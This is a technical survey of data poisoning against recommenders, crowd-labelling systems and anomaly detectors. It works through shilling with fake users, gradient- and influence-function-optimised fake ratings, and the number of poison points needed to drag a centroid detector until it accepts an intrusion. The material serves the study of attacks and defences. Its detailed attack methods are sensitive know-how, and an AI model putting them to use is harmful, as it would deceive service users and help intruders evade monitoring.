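# Data poisoning of recommender, crowdsourcing and anomaly-detection systems

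## How recommenders, crowd labels and anomaly detectors learn from data an attacker can add

Data poisoning means adding or altering data that a system learns from so that its later output serves the attacker. Recommenders, crowd-labelling systems and anomaly detectors are natural targets because strangers supply most of the data they learn from. A recommender suggests films, goods or news to its users based on what they and others have rated, clicked or bought. A crowd-labelling system puts the same questions to many workers, usually online and for small payments, and combines their answers. An anomaly detector monitors activity such as network traffic, learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when traffic differs from it. Anybody can open an account, sign up as a worker or send packets over a network, and some of the people who do have a reason to cheat.

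### Recommenders

Most recommenders in the poisoning literature use collaborative filtering, which assumes that people whose tastes agreed in the past will agree again. In a small example, four users rate films from 1 to 5, and one of them, Ana, has not rated film S.

| | Film P | Film Q | Film R | Film S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cara | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
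| Dan | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

To fill such a gap, Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, used a standard formula:

predicted rating = user's own average + Σ [similarity × (neighbour's rating − neighbour's average)] ÷ Σ |similarity|

The similarity of two users is the correlation between their ratings, calculated here over the films both have rated. Like Ana, Ben and Cara prefer P to Q and Q to R in even steps, so each has a correlation of 1 with her. Dan has the opposite preferences, so his correlation with her is −1, and the prediction leaves him out because Lam and Riedl ignored negative correlations. Ben and Cara each rated S 1.5 points below their own average (2.5 for Ben, 3.5 for Cara). Ana's average is 3, so the formula predicts that she would give S a 1.5, and the service will not recommend it to her.

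Now suppose the distributor of film S opens an account and rates P, Q and R exactly as Ana did, but gives S a 5. The new account also correlates perfectly with Ana, and its rating of S is 1.5 above its average. The three deviations now average −0.5, so Ana's predicted rating rises to 2.5. A second such account raises it to 3, and a third account raises it to 3.3. Researchers call such an account a fake user, S the target item, and P, Q and R filler items, which make the account look ordinary and link it to real users. Older papers call the attack "shilling" or "profile injection". A real service is harder to manipulate than this example. Lam and Riedl's version used the 20 most similar users and discounted any correlation based on few shared ratings, so a fake user with only a handful of filler items would have had little influence.

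Matrix factorisation reaches its predictions by another route. It gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, a vector, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, write the training task as a search for the user vectors *x* and item vectors *y* that minimise

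Σ (known rating − *x*·*y*)² + λ (Σ‖*x*‖² + Σ‖*y*‖²)

where the first sum runs over the known ratings and the λ term penalises large numbers, which keeps the model from fitting quirks of the data. For the table above, with λ at zero, Ana and Ben can both have the vector (3, 2), Cara (4, 1) and Dan (3, −2), while P has (1, 1), Q (1, 0) and R (1, −1). Cara's rating of P then comes out as 4×1 + 1×1 = 5, as it should. The best fit for S is about (0.65, −0.51), and that gives Ana a predicted rating of roughly 0.9, which a service would round up to 1.

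The fake account from before has the same vector as Ana and rates film S a 5. If the other vectors stay fixed, the best fit for S moves to about (0.82, −0.01), and Ana's predicted rating for S rises to about 2.4. The attacker can change this prediction without altering Ana's ratings because every user's prediction for film S depends on that film's vector.

*Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes how a graph recommender represents the same records as a graph, with users and items as nodes and each interaction as an edge between them. Some methods follow random walks along the edges from a user and recommend the items where the walks most often end. Graph neural networks give every node a vector and repeatedly blend it with the vectors of its neighbours, which moves a user's vector closer to those of items that similar users have chosen. An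 attacker who creates a fake user adds a node to the graph and chooses its edges. An edge to the target item and another to a popular film create a short path between the target and everyone who watched that film.

### Crowd labels and anomaly detectors

The simplest way to combine a crowd's answers is a majority vote. Truth discovery instead estimates the right answers and each worker's reliability together, using only the workers' answers. A typical method starts with the majority answers, scores each worker by how often they matched them, recounts the votes with more weight for higher scorers, and repeats the last two steps until the answers settle. Suppose three workers say that a photograph shows a wolf and two say that it shows a dog. If the three have matched the provisional answers on 60% of the other photographs and the two on 95%, and those rates serve as weights, dog wins by 1.9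 to 1.8. This weighting helps if the two are careful people, but it also lets an attacker who runs both accounts impose a wrong label by answering honestly until this photograph comes up.

*Network Traffic Anomaly Detection* (Huang, Al-Azzawi and Brani, 2014) describes a common anomaly detector design based on principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The operator records the traffic volume on every network link in each time slot. Volumes on different links tend to rise and fall together over the day, and in the paper's three sets of network data, the first three or four directions capture most of the variation. The detector treats variation along those directions as normal. It splits each new measurement into a part that lies along them and a remainder, and raises an alarm when the squared length of the remainder passes a threshold.

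Such a detector needs no description of any attack in advance, so it can catch attacks nobody has seen before. But for the same reason, it treats large variation as normal no matter who causes it. An attacker can exploit this by injecting traffic, called chaff, to change what the detector treats as normal.

These systems use quite different mathematics, but they all learn from data an attacker can add to. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Recommendation*, trace the weakness of collaborative filtering to its central idea, that anyone's actions can change what other people see, and to its lack of a built-in way to tell an honest user from a malicious one. Crowdsourcing systems have the same weakness with workers, and anomaly detectors with senders of traffic. Operators also retrain these systems, or recompute their estimates, as new data arrive, so an attacker who missed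 the first training run can try again at the next.

Usually nobody has the right answers to check the data against. There is no record of what Ana would think of film S, a company pays a crowd for labels because it doesn't have them, and a network operator has no complete list of past intrusions. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) describes the same difficulty in malware detection, where the labels that online services attach to samples often contain errors and a malicious user can gradually degrade a system by giving wrong feedback.

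### Poisoning and evasion

A poisoning attack tampers with the data a system learns from. Evasion, the other main attack on learning systems, leaves the trained system unchanged and alters only its input, as when a spammer rewords a message until the filter lets it through. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) assumes that a poisoner does not alter the later test data, and names systems that operators retrain on data collected during use as possible targets. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) use the older terms "causative" for attacks on training data and "exploratory" for attacks that exploit the finished classifier. They consider causative attacks a practical concern because an outsider can seldom get into an existing training database but can often add new entries to it.

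An intruder who spreads an attack thinly enough to stay under an anomaly detector's alarm threshold is evading the detector, while one who sends chaff for weeks beforehand, so that the retrained detector no longer flags the attack, is poisoning it. Evasion and poisoning are harder to distinguish in some of the other systems. The neighbour formula above has no separate training stage because the ratings table is itself the model, so a new rating can affect other people's predictions as soon as it arrives. A truth-discovery method likewise estimates workers' reliability from the same answers it combines.

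Some recommenders train partly on their users' own devices, which send updates to a central server. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts those updates directly. Model poisoning requires more control over the training process than submitting a false rating or label does.

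### What the attacker wants, can afford and knows

Lam and Riedl call promoting an item a "push" and demoting it a "nuke". An attacker may also want to damage the whole system, so that users lose faith in it and perhaps move to a competitor. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, expressed these aims as quantities that a computer can maximise. Their availability attack maximises the sum of squared changes in the predictions for all the ratings that users have not given. Their integrity attack maximises a weighted sum of the predicted ratings of chosen items, with the weights set by the attacker. A hybrid attack combines the two objectives. Li and colleagues noted that a negative weight on the availability part lets an attacker promote the chosen items while changing other predictions as little as possible.

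Cheng and colleagues judge that attacks on single items are easier and more common in practice than attacks on a whole system, which researchers often use to test how robust the system is. Attackers can also poison an anomaly detector to hide a later intrusion, a goal with no counterpart in attacks on recommenders. The added data helps the attacker only if the detector then misses the intrusion.

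Every attacker works within a budget. Fang and colleagues allow a fixed number of fake users, each of whom rates the target item and up to a set number of filler items, using whole numbers on the service's own scale. They limit the fillers because an account that rates too many items is easy to spot. Li and colleagues set similar limits. Lam and Riedl also count the effort of getting past tests that block automated sign-ups and of learning about the system. For a crowd-labelling system, the budget is the number of workers and the number of answers per worker. For a detector, it is the amount of chaff and the time available to send it.

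Papers usually report the number of fake participants as a percentage, called the attack size, but some calculate it as a share of real users and others as a share of all users. Adding 50 fake users to 1,000 real ones gives an attack size of 5% by the first method and 4.8% by the second. The gap grows with the number of fake users, and adding 500 gives 50% by the first method and 33% by the second. Li and colleagues use the share of real users. Lam and Riedl give plain numbers, between 25 and 100 fake users in a dataset with 7,463 real ones, or about 0.3% to 1.3% of the real users.

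The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the attacker's budget. With full knowledge, the attacker has the data and the algorithm. With partial knowledge, the attacker has only part of them, such as a sample of the ratings. In the black-box case, the attacker does not know the algorithm, but may train a surrogate model and design poison on it, hoping that the poison will transfer, meaning that it will also work on the real system. The terms vary between papers. Cheng and colleagues call an attack "gray-box" when the attacker knows the algorithm but not its parameters, which is narrower than partial knowledge as defined here.

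Researchers disagree about how much knowledge to assume an attacker has. Li and colleagues assume full knowledge, following the cryptographic principle that a system should be safe even when the enemy knows how it works. They also argue that an insider could reveal the algorithm and its settings. In their survey of attacks and defences, Wang and colleagues argue that attackers typically face a black box and know little about either the training data or the algorithm. Both positions can be right because they serve different purposes. A full-knowledge experiment shows an operator how bad an attack could get, but it is a poor guide to what a shopkeeper with fifty false accounts would achieve.

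### The hit ratio

The usual measure of success for attacks that promote an item is the hit ratio, written HR@N. Fang and colleagues define it as the fraction of normal users whose list of N recommendations contains the target item. Suppose the target item ranks 2nd, 3rd, 7th, 15th and 40th for a service's five normal users. It appears in two of their lists when N is 3, so HR@3 is 40%, and in three when N is 10, so HR@10 is 60%. The same attack looks stronger when N is larger, so hit ratios for different N are not comparable.

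The relative increase in hit ratio also depends on its starting value. If an item appears in the lists of 2 out of 1,000 users before an attack and 60 afterwards, its hit ratio has grown thirtyfold, but 94% of users' lists still don't include it.

Earlier studies had mostly measured how far an attack shifted predicted ratings. Lam and Riedl objected that a shift from 2 to 3 matters far less than one from 4 to 5, since an item with a predicted rating of 3 seldom appears in anyone's recommendation list. They proposed measuring the average number of target items in a user's list, with ties broken at random. In their example, a list has five places and there are two target items. One ranks second and counts as 1. The other ties with two other items for the last two places, so it has a two-in-three chance of appearing, for a total of about 1.67. With a single target item and no ties, this measure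 equals the hit ratio. They set the list length at 40 because the median search for recommendations on MovieLens, the film site their research group ran, ended within the first 40 films.

### From shilling to optimised attacks

Cheng and colleagues date the first discussion of attacks on collaborative filtering to work by Michael O'Mahony and others in 2002. They credit O'Mahony, Hurley and colleagues (2004), in *Collaborative recommendation*, with the first formal definitions of several basic attack strategies. Lam and Riedl built on that work in the same year. They tested a second algorithm, which compares items, whereas the neighbour formula compares users. They also measured the attacks' effects on recommendation lists as well as on predicted ratings. Their attacker could not see the ratings table and had only broad statistics, such as each film's average rating, which many sites publish.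 O'Mahony (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, reported that attacks could succeed even with little such knowledge.

These early attacks followed fixed rules. Each fake account gave the target item the top or bottom rating, and its filler ratings were random values around an average. Such attacks take little effort and work on many systems, but they leave a pattern that a defender can learn to recognise, and they do not use what the attacker may know about the algorithm.

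The alternative came from research on classifiers. Biggio and colleagues studied the support vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary whose position depends on a small number of the training examples. They copied a training example and switched its label. They then repeatedly calculated which small change to the copy would most increase the classifier's errors after training on it, made that change and updated the classifier. In the runs they show, on pairs of handwritten digits with 100 training images, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Switching the label alone did much less harm.

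Biggio and colleagues wrote that earlier researchers had studied poisoning only for simple anomaly detectors, and cited papers from 2006 to 2010. Their account overlooks a decade of shilling research, which suggests that the two fields had little contact at the time. In 2016, Li and colleagues connected them by applying the gradient technique to matrix factorisation, with fake users' ratings in place of the poisoned image. The attacker then faces a two-level problem of choosing the data that will help most after the system has trained on them. Solving it directly means retraining the model for every candidate set of false ratings, which is too slow for all but the smallest systems. Fang and colleagues reduced the computation partly by using influence functions, which estimate how a trained model's output would change if one data point had slightly more or less weight.

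## How influence functions choose the false data

An attacker who cannot retrain the recommender for every candidate set of false ratings can calculate how the trained model would change if one of those ratings were slightly higher or lower, then adjust the ratings step by step to make the attack more effective. Influence functions come from the same calculation.

### The two-level problem

Let *P* be the poison and θ the model's parameters, which in matrix factorisation are all the numbers in the user and item vectors. Training on the honest data plus *P* yields the parameters θ(*P*), and the attacker wants to

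minimise *A*(θ(*P*)) over *P*, where θ(*P*) is the θ that minimises *L*(θ, *P*)

*L* is the operator's training loss on all the data, and *A* is the attacker's loss, which falls as the target item rises in users' recommendation lists. The attacker can change θ only through *P*. The same formulation applies to crowdsourced labels if truth discovery replaces training.

Even a small problem offers an enormous number of choices for *P*. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, worked with data in which a user has either clicked an item or not. Their toy test has 100 fake users and 300 items, which allows 2^30,000 different sets of fake clicks. A gradient makes the search manageable because it gives the direction in which to change each false rating. By the chain rule,

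d*A*/d*P* = d*A*/dθ × dθ/d*P*

The attacker chose *A* and can differentiate it directly. The term dθ/d*P* is harder, because θ comes out of a whole training run and there is usually no formula for it. But a completed training run ends where the loss is flat:

∇*L*(θ(*P*), *P*) = 0

Here ∇*L* is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. If the attacker changes *P* a little and the operator retrains, the new parameters satisfy this stationarity condition too. Differentiating it with respect to *P* gives

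*H* × dθ/d*P* + ∂(∇*L*)/∂*P* = 0, and hence dθ/d*P* = −*H*⁻¹ × ∂(∇*L*)/∂*P*

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves. Changing the poison changes the loss's gradient, so the parameters move to a new point where the gradient is zero. They move far in directions where the loss curves gently and hardly at all where it curves steeply. The inverse Hessian converts the change in the gradient into the change in the parameters.

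The attacker can train a copy of the model on the current poison, use this gradient to move each false rating a small step in the helpful direction, and train again. The inverse Hessian takes the most computation. Fang and colleagues trained one of their models on ratings from Yelp, with 11,534 users, 25,229 items and 64 numbers in each vector. That model has about 2.35 million parameters, so its Hessian has some 5.5 trillion entries, too many to invert directly. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) explain in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that practical methods use repeated approximation to calculate only the product of the inverse Hessian and the one vector they need, without writing out the matrix.

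### Up-weighting one point

An influence function applies the same argument to the weight of a data point and leaves its content alone. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s to study how much a single observation can sway an estimate, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it into machine learning in 2017. Suppose the operator trains on *n* points and gives one point *z* a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

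(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*zᵢ*, θ) + ε ℓ(*z*, θ)

where ℓ is the loss on a single point. At ε = 0 the slope of the sum is zero. A little extra weight tilts the loss by ε∇ℓ(*z*), and the parameters respond as before:

dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*, θ)

Multiplying this by the slope of any output *f*, such as the predicted rating of the target item, gives the influence of *z* on that output:

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*, θ)

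To add a new point, ε is set to 1/*n*, and to remove an existing one, it is set to −1/*n*. The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate as ε moves from 0 to that value, which causes most of the errors below. *CUPID* (2025), which uses influence functions to select training data for robots, gives the formula for adding a point and specifies that the Hessian excludes the new point.

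Attackers can use influence functions in two ways. They can estimate how a candidate fake rating would affect the target item before adding it, then improve that rating with the gradient from the two-level problem. They can also estimate how the target's predicted ratings would change if each real user were missing from the data, rank the users by that effect, and design fake accounts around the most influential ones. Fang and colleagues use influence functions in the second way, but compute the fake ratings with the kind of gradient used in the first.

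### A worked example

Take a single item whose vector is just one number, *y*. Four honest users, each with the vector 1, have rated it 2, and the penalty λ is 1. The operator picks the *y* that minimises

4(2 − *y*)² + *y*²

The slope is zero at *y* = 8/5 = 1.6, so everyone's predicted rating is 1.6. Now a fake user with the vector 1 rates the item 5. Training minimises

4(2 − *y*)² + (5 − *y*)² + *y*²

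and *y* rises to 13/6, or about 2.17, a change of 0.57.

The influence function estimates the rise without retraining. The loss here is a sum, so the factors of 1/*n* cancel. The Hessian of the original loss is 2 × (4 + 1) = 10. At *y* = 1.6, the slope of the new rating's loss is −2 × (5 − 1.6) = −6.8. Dividing 6.8 by 10 gives an estimated rise of 0.68, which is 20% too high. The estimate gets much worse with more fake users.

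| Fake users | *y* after retraining | Actual change | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.17 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 3.11 | 1.51 | 2.72 |
| 10 | 3.87 | 2.27 | 6.80 |

With ten fake users, the estimate of *y* is 8.4, although the rating scale ends at 5. The estimate is too high because it treats each fake user as the first one added to the original data. Each fake rating actually joins the data and adds 2 to the Hessian, so later ones shift *y* less. With *k* fake users, the true change in *y* is 3.4*k*/(5 + *k*). The estimated change is 3.4*k*/5, which is too large by a factor of (5 + *k*)/5.

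Updating the Hessian removes the error. With one fake user, the Hessian becomes 12, which gives 6.8/12 = 0.57. With four, it becomes 18, which gives 27.2/18 = 1.51. Statisticians call this a Newton step. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) shows that it is exact when the loss is quadratic, as it is here. But it needs a new inverse Hessian for every group of points, whereas influence functions use the same inverse for all groups.

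For removals, the error has the opposite sign. If the operator starts from the data with four fake users, where *y* is 3.11, influence functions estimate that deleting them will lower *y* by 0.84, but the actual drop is 1.51. A defender who uses influence scores to look for a harmful group will therefore tend to underestimate the group's effect.

The error also shrinks as the item gets more honest ratings, but so does the effect of the fakes. If 4,000 honest users had rated it, the estimate for four fakes would be only 0.1% too high, but the fakes would move *y* by just 0.003.

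### Gradients for matrix factorisation

In matrix factorisation the stationarity condition splits into one equation for each vector. Let *w* be a fake user's rating of an item, *z* the fake user's vector, *y* the item's vector and *x* the vector of an honest user who rated the item *r*. The equation for the item is then

λ*y* = Σ (*r* − *x*·*y*) *x* + (*w* − *z*·*y*) *z*

with the sum running over those honest users. If every user's vector stays fixed, a small change in *w* moves the item's vector at the rate

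d*y*/d*w* = (λ*I* + Σ *xx*ᵀ + *zz*ᵀ)⁻¹ *z*

where *I* is the identity matrix. The matrix in brackets is half the Hessian for that one item, and in Fang and colleagues' tests it has only 64 rows and 64 columns, so inverting it takes a computer almost no time. In the worked example it is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, and each extra point on the fake rating adds 1/6 to *y*. A fake rating of 4 gives a *y* of 2, and a 5 gives 13/6.

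The basic attack by Li and colleagues uses these gradients to adjust the fake ratings. It starts by giving each fake user random ratings for randomly chosen items. It then retrains the recommender on the real and fake data, moves every fake rating a step along the gradient, and sets any rating outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. It repeats the retraining and adjustment until the ratings settle.

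Real people don't choose films at random, so fake accounts that do are easy to spot. A second version of the attack pulls each fake rating towards the item's real average and adds random noise at each step. One setting controls how much harm the attacker gives up to make the accounts look more ordinary. At the end, each fake user keeps only the items with the largest ratings in absolute value, up to the limit on items per user.

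Li and colleagues also attacked nuclear norm minimisation, which fills in the whole ratings table at once while penalising complicated tables. Its training problem is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global one, but the penalty has kinks where it has no ordinary derivative, so they replaced the stationarity condition with a generalised version that allows for kinks.

### The S-attack

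Fang and colleagues aim to maximise the hit ratio directly. This problem is NP-hard in general when ratings are whole numbers, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their S-attack finds an approximate solution by building one fake user at a time and adding each to the data before building the next.

Gradients need quantities that vary smoothly, and neither whole-number ratings nor hits do. The attack therefore lets each fake rating take any value between zero and the maximum. It replaces the hit ratio with a ranking loss, which compares the target with every item *i* on a user's current list and adds

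*g* = 1/(1 + e^(−gap/*b*)), where gap = predicted rating of *i* − predicted rating of target

This is close to 1 when the target trails item *i* and close to 0 when it leads. The width *b* is 0.01 in the experiments, which makes the curve very steep. A target that trails by 0.02 contributes about 0.88, and one that leads by 0.02 contributes 0.12. At a gap of 0.1 the gradient has almost vanished, so the attack concentrates mostly on users whose lists the target has nearly entered. Because each fake account may rate only a few items, a further penalty on the size of the fake ratings pushes most of them towards zero.

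The "S" stands for a set of influential users. Instead of summing the loss over everyone, the attack sums it over 400 real users who matter most to the target's predictions. To find them, it estimates how removing one rating would change the target's predicted rating for each user, and adds up the absolute values of those changes. A real user's score π is the total over all the ratings that user has given, and the influence of a set is the total over its members:

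*F*(*S*) = Σ π(*k*) for all users *k* in *S*

Fang and colleagues describe finding the best set of users of a given size as NP-hard. They pick users greedily, taking the highest scorer each time, and prove that the result has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible influence. Such guarantees are useful when one user's value depends on who else is in the set. But *F* is a plain sum, so a user's score doesn't depend on the rest of the set. The greedy method therefore finds the best set exactly, by taking the 400 highest scorers, and the guarantee is unnecessary.

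The guarantee also applies to the sum of the estimates, which can be far from the actual effect of removing all 400 users because, as in the worked example, a sum ignores how members of a group alter one another's effects. Taking absolute values adds another distortion. If one of a user's ratings raises a prediction by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the user scores 0.6, even though the same estimates imply that removing both ratings would leave the prediction unchanged.

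Once the attack has selected the influential users, it uses the gradient above to lower their ranking loss, then takes the 20 items with the largest resulting fake ratings as fillers. Fang and colleagues use the optimised ratings only to choose these items, because the values themselves might not look like a normal user's ratings. The fake user instead gives the target the maximum rating and each filler a random rating from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of that item's real ratings.

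The influential set helped slightly. Fang and colleagues compared it with the full set of users at five attack sizes on each of two datasets. It gave a higher hit ratio in nine of the ten comparisons, always by less than two percentage points. A random set of 400 users did worse than either, so the influence scores carry some information. Weighting every user by influence worked better than using the influential set, but took more computation. Fang and colleagues also adapted the selection to a recommender based on random walks.

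### Did earlier attacks ignore retraining?

Tang and colleagues argued that earlier researchers got the gradient wrong. They divided it into a direct term, for poison that appears directly in the attacker's loss, and a retraining term, for poison that acts through the trained parameters. They wrote that four earlier studies, including those of Li and Fang, had "completely ignored" the retraining term, and that they had not found the two-level formulation explicitly discussed in the literature.

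Neither statement is true of Li and colleagues, who set out the two-level problem, applied the chain rule to it and spent most of their method section on how the trained vectors respond to the fake ratings. Fang and colleagues also differentiate the item vectors. The disagreement is partly about terminology, as a later passage by Tang and colleagues shows. Li's model trains by alternating least squares, which solves for the user vectors and the item vectors in turn. When the user vectors are held constant, the item vectors have an explicit formula that contains the fake ratings. Tang's group includes the derivative of that formula in the direct term, even though it measures a response to retraining.

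Fake ratings change the vectors of items, and an honest user's vector depends on the vectors of the items that person has rated. The fake ratings therefore change honest users' vectors too, but both earlier papers set this change to zero.

Suppose the vectors of all five users in the worked example train along with *y*, each with a penalty of 1. The honest users' predicted rating before the attack is now 1.5, and one fake rating of 5 raises it to 1.69. An attacker who froze the honest vectors at their old values would expect 1.87, a rise about twice as large as the true one. As *y* grows, the honest users' own ratings of 2 pull their vectors back down, and the attacker's calculation leaves this out. The error is probably smaller for people who have not rated the target, since their vectors respond only through the other items they have rated.

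Tang and colleagues computed the retraining term by unrolling, storing every step of a training run and differentiating back through all of them. On their toy dataset, with 900 real users, unrolling all 100 steps gave a hit ratio of 0.568 for lists of ten, while unrolling 5% of them gave 0.368. The more exact gradient clearly helped, but the test compared more unrolling with less, so it did not measure how much Li's omission weakens the attack.

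When their surrogate was an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, unrolling many steps gave a better attack than using the direct term alone, but unrolling all 100 did not give the best one. They suspect that a little noise in the gradient helps the search escape poor solutions.

Tang and colleagues also designed poison on surrogate models and tested it on different recommenders, using venue check-ins from the Gowalla network. Poison from matrix factorisation with partial unrolling transferred well, while poison from a Li-style gradient did much worse in most cases. However, the two surrogates were also trained with different algorithms, which could explain some of the gap. With the autoencoder, where only the gradient differed, unrolling did not improve transfer in most cases. The earlier gradients were inexact, as Tang and colleagues say, but it is still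 unclear how much this weakens attacks on an unknown system.

### How accurate influence estimates are

The worked example has one parameter and a quadratic loss. Koh and colleagues tested larger models, using logistic regression, a classifier whose training problem is convex. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups of training points, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. They put similar points together in many groups to make the estimates as inaccurate as possible. They then removed each group in turn, retrained the model and compared the result with the influence estimate.

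The estimates ranked the groups well, with a Spearman's rank correlation (1 when two orderings agree completely) between 0.89 and 0.99. Their sizes were often far off, and mostly too small. Koh and colleagues note that the estimates tend to be too large for added points, which is the poisoner's case and fits the worked example. The ranking is enough for choosing which real users to focus on, but an attacker who relied on the sizes to work out how many accounts to buy would buy too few.

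Influence estimates do not guarantee a good ranking either. Koh and colleagues constructed data on which the influence estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs, and could not fully explain why the estimates work so much better on real datasets. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) added second-order terms to account for larger changes in the data, which improved the correlation for linear models.

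Matrix factorisation falls outside this theory because its loss is not convex in the user and item vectors together. Applying the same rotation to all the vectors leaves every prediction and every penalty unchanged, so the loss is flat in some directions and the full Hessian has no inverse. A common remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal. This makes the Hessian invertible but changes the quantity that the formula estimates.

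Neural networks have the same problem and others. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) trained a network on measurements of iris flowers, keeping it small enough that they could calculate its Hessian exactly. They then compared the influence estimates for the most influential training points with the results of retraining. The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters like the λ term above, and 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, even the retrained models were too noisy to be a reliable check on the estimates.

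The reasons were still unclear when Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined those experiments and the ways researchers validate the estimates in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, although Bae and colleagues had already offered an explanation. Retraining normally starts from new random values and can end at a different solution, while an influence estimate describes a small move away from the existing one. Damping also keeps the estimated parameters close to their old values. Finally, most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so some of the change after retraining comes from training for longer rather than from removing the point. These differences accounted for most of the gap. The errors from the linear approximation and the approximate inverse were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

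Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate how the model would change if a training point were removed but its predictions and parameters had to stay close to the current ones, rather than how it would change if retrained from scratch. They call this the proximal Bregman response function, and argue that it is good enough for finding mislabelled examples and for poisoning. For poisoning, that seems to depend on how the operator retrains. The estimate is fairly close to what happens when a service updates yesterday's model with today's ratings, but not when it starts afresh every week.

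Later papers have adopted this reinterpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied it to language models, replacing the Hessian with a damped Gauss-Newton matrix, which cannot have negative curvature. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses the same substitute and treats the result as the exact influence on the altered objective. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice, whereas *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) called the method practical and theoretically grounded. Both views can be right if the method is accurate for the altered objective but not for the original one.

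*Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) is meant to approximate the effect of actual retraining more closely. It takes a separate Newton step for each point in a group and adds up the results, so the estimate is still a simple sum. In the worked example, this raises the estimated effect of deleting four fake users from 0.84 to 0.94, but the true effect is 1.51. The estimate is still too low because the method corrects the error for each account but doesn't account for how the accounts reinforce one another. The method is designed for models with very many parameters, and the example has only one.

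*MAGIC* (2025), described in its title as near-optimal for deep learning, is a method for predicting a model's output directly from the weights on its training data. Like the attack by Tang and colleagues, it uses unrolling. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that such methods promise to match retraining more closely, but they left them out of their tests because the methods scale poorly to many queries.

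Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores identify the right data. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contain a particular fact or grammatical pattern, and confirmed that the model had learned it from those sentences. They then tested whether three approximations of influence could find the sentences. The top-scoring examples were relevant on average, but did not always contain the fact or pattern. An attacker who uses influence scores to pick real users faces a similar risk, because a user can score highly for reasons largely unrelated to who will see the target item. Fang and colleagues' evidence that the scores work for recommenders is indirect. Choosing users by score raised the hit ratio slightly compared with using everyone, which could happen even if many of the individual estimates were wrong.

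## What theory proves about the harm injected data can do

Influence functions estimate the effect of a particular set of false data. A proof can cover every attack, including those not yet invented, as long as its assumptions hold. The most important assumption is usually a limit on how much of the data the attacker supplies.

### A detector with a moving centre

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a simpler detector than the one based on principal component analysis. It represents each event, such as a request to a web server, as a point in space, and the centre of normal activity is the mean of the points it has learned from. A new point more than a distance *r* from the centre raises an alarm. Any other point counts as normal and joins the training data, which moves the centre slightly. An attacker whose intrusion would raise an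 alarm can therefore send points that pass as normal but drag the centre towards the intrusion, until the detector accepts it.

Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the current centre, and can add points but not change or delete existing ones. They consider this realistic because anyone who can watch the same network traffic can work out roughly what the detector has learned. The attacker's best move is to put each new point on the line from the centre to the intrusion, at distance *r* from the centre, the farthest the detector will accept.

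If the detector keeps all its data and starts with *n* points, the first poison point moves the centre by *r*/(*n* + 1), the next by *r*/(*n* + 2), and so on. After *i* poison points,

shift = *r* × [1/(*n* + 1) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*)] ≤ *r* ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

Each point moves the mean less than the one before because the mean includes more data. Solving for *i* gives about *n*(e^(shift/*r*) − 1) points. With *n* = 1,000, a shift of 3*r* takes about 19,100 points and a shift of 4*r* about 53,600. Nelson and Joseph had already found this exponential growth in 2006.

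A detector that never forgets is slow to adapt when honest traffic changes, so many detectors store a fixed number of points. Suppose each new point displaces an average old one. The number of points stays at *n*, every poison point moves the centre by the full *r*/*n*, and

shift = *r* × *i*/*n*

Now a shift of 3*r* takes only 3,000 points. Discarding a stored point at random gives the same result on average.

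Kloft and Laskov also treat discarding the oldest point as essentially equivalent, but it makes the attacker's job easier. The first points discarded are honest ones near the original centre, which were limiting how far the centre could move. If those honest points average out to the original centre, the same calculation gives about 1,670 poison points for a shift of 3*r*. The table shows roughly how many poison points an attacker needs when *n* is 1,000.

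| Shift of the centre | Detector keeps everything | New point replaces an average one | New point replaces the oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18*r* | 197 | 180 | 166 |
| *r* | 1,720 | 1,000 | 694 |
| 3*r* | 19,100 | 3,000 | 1,670 |

The smallest shift is the most realistic, because the 20 kinds of web exploit that Kloft and Laskov measured lay only about 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. At that distance, keeping all the data hardly slows the attacker down.

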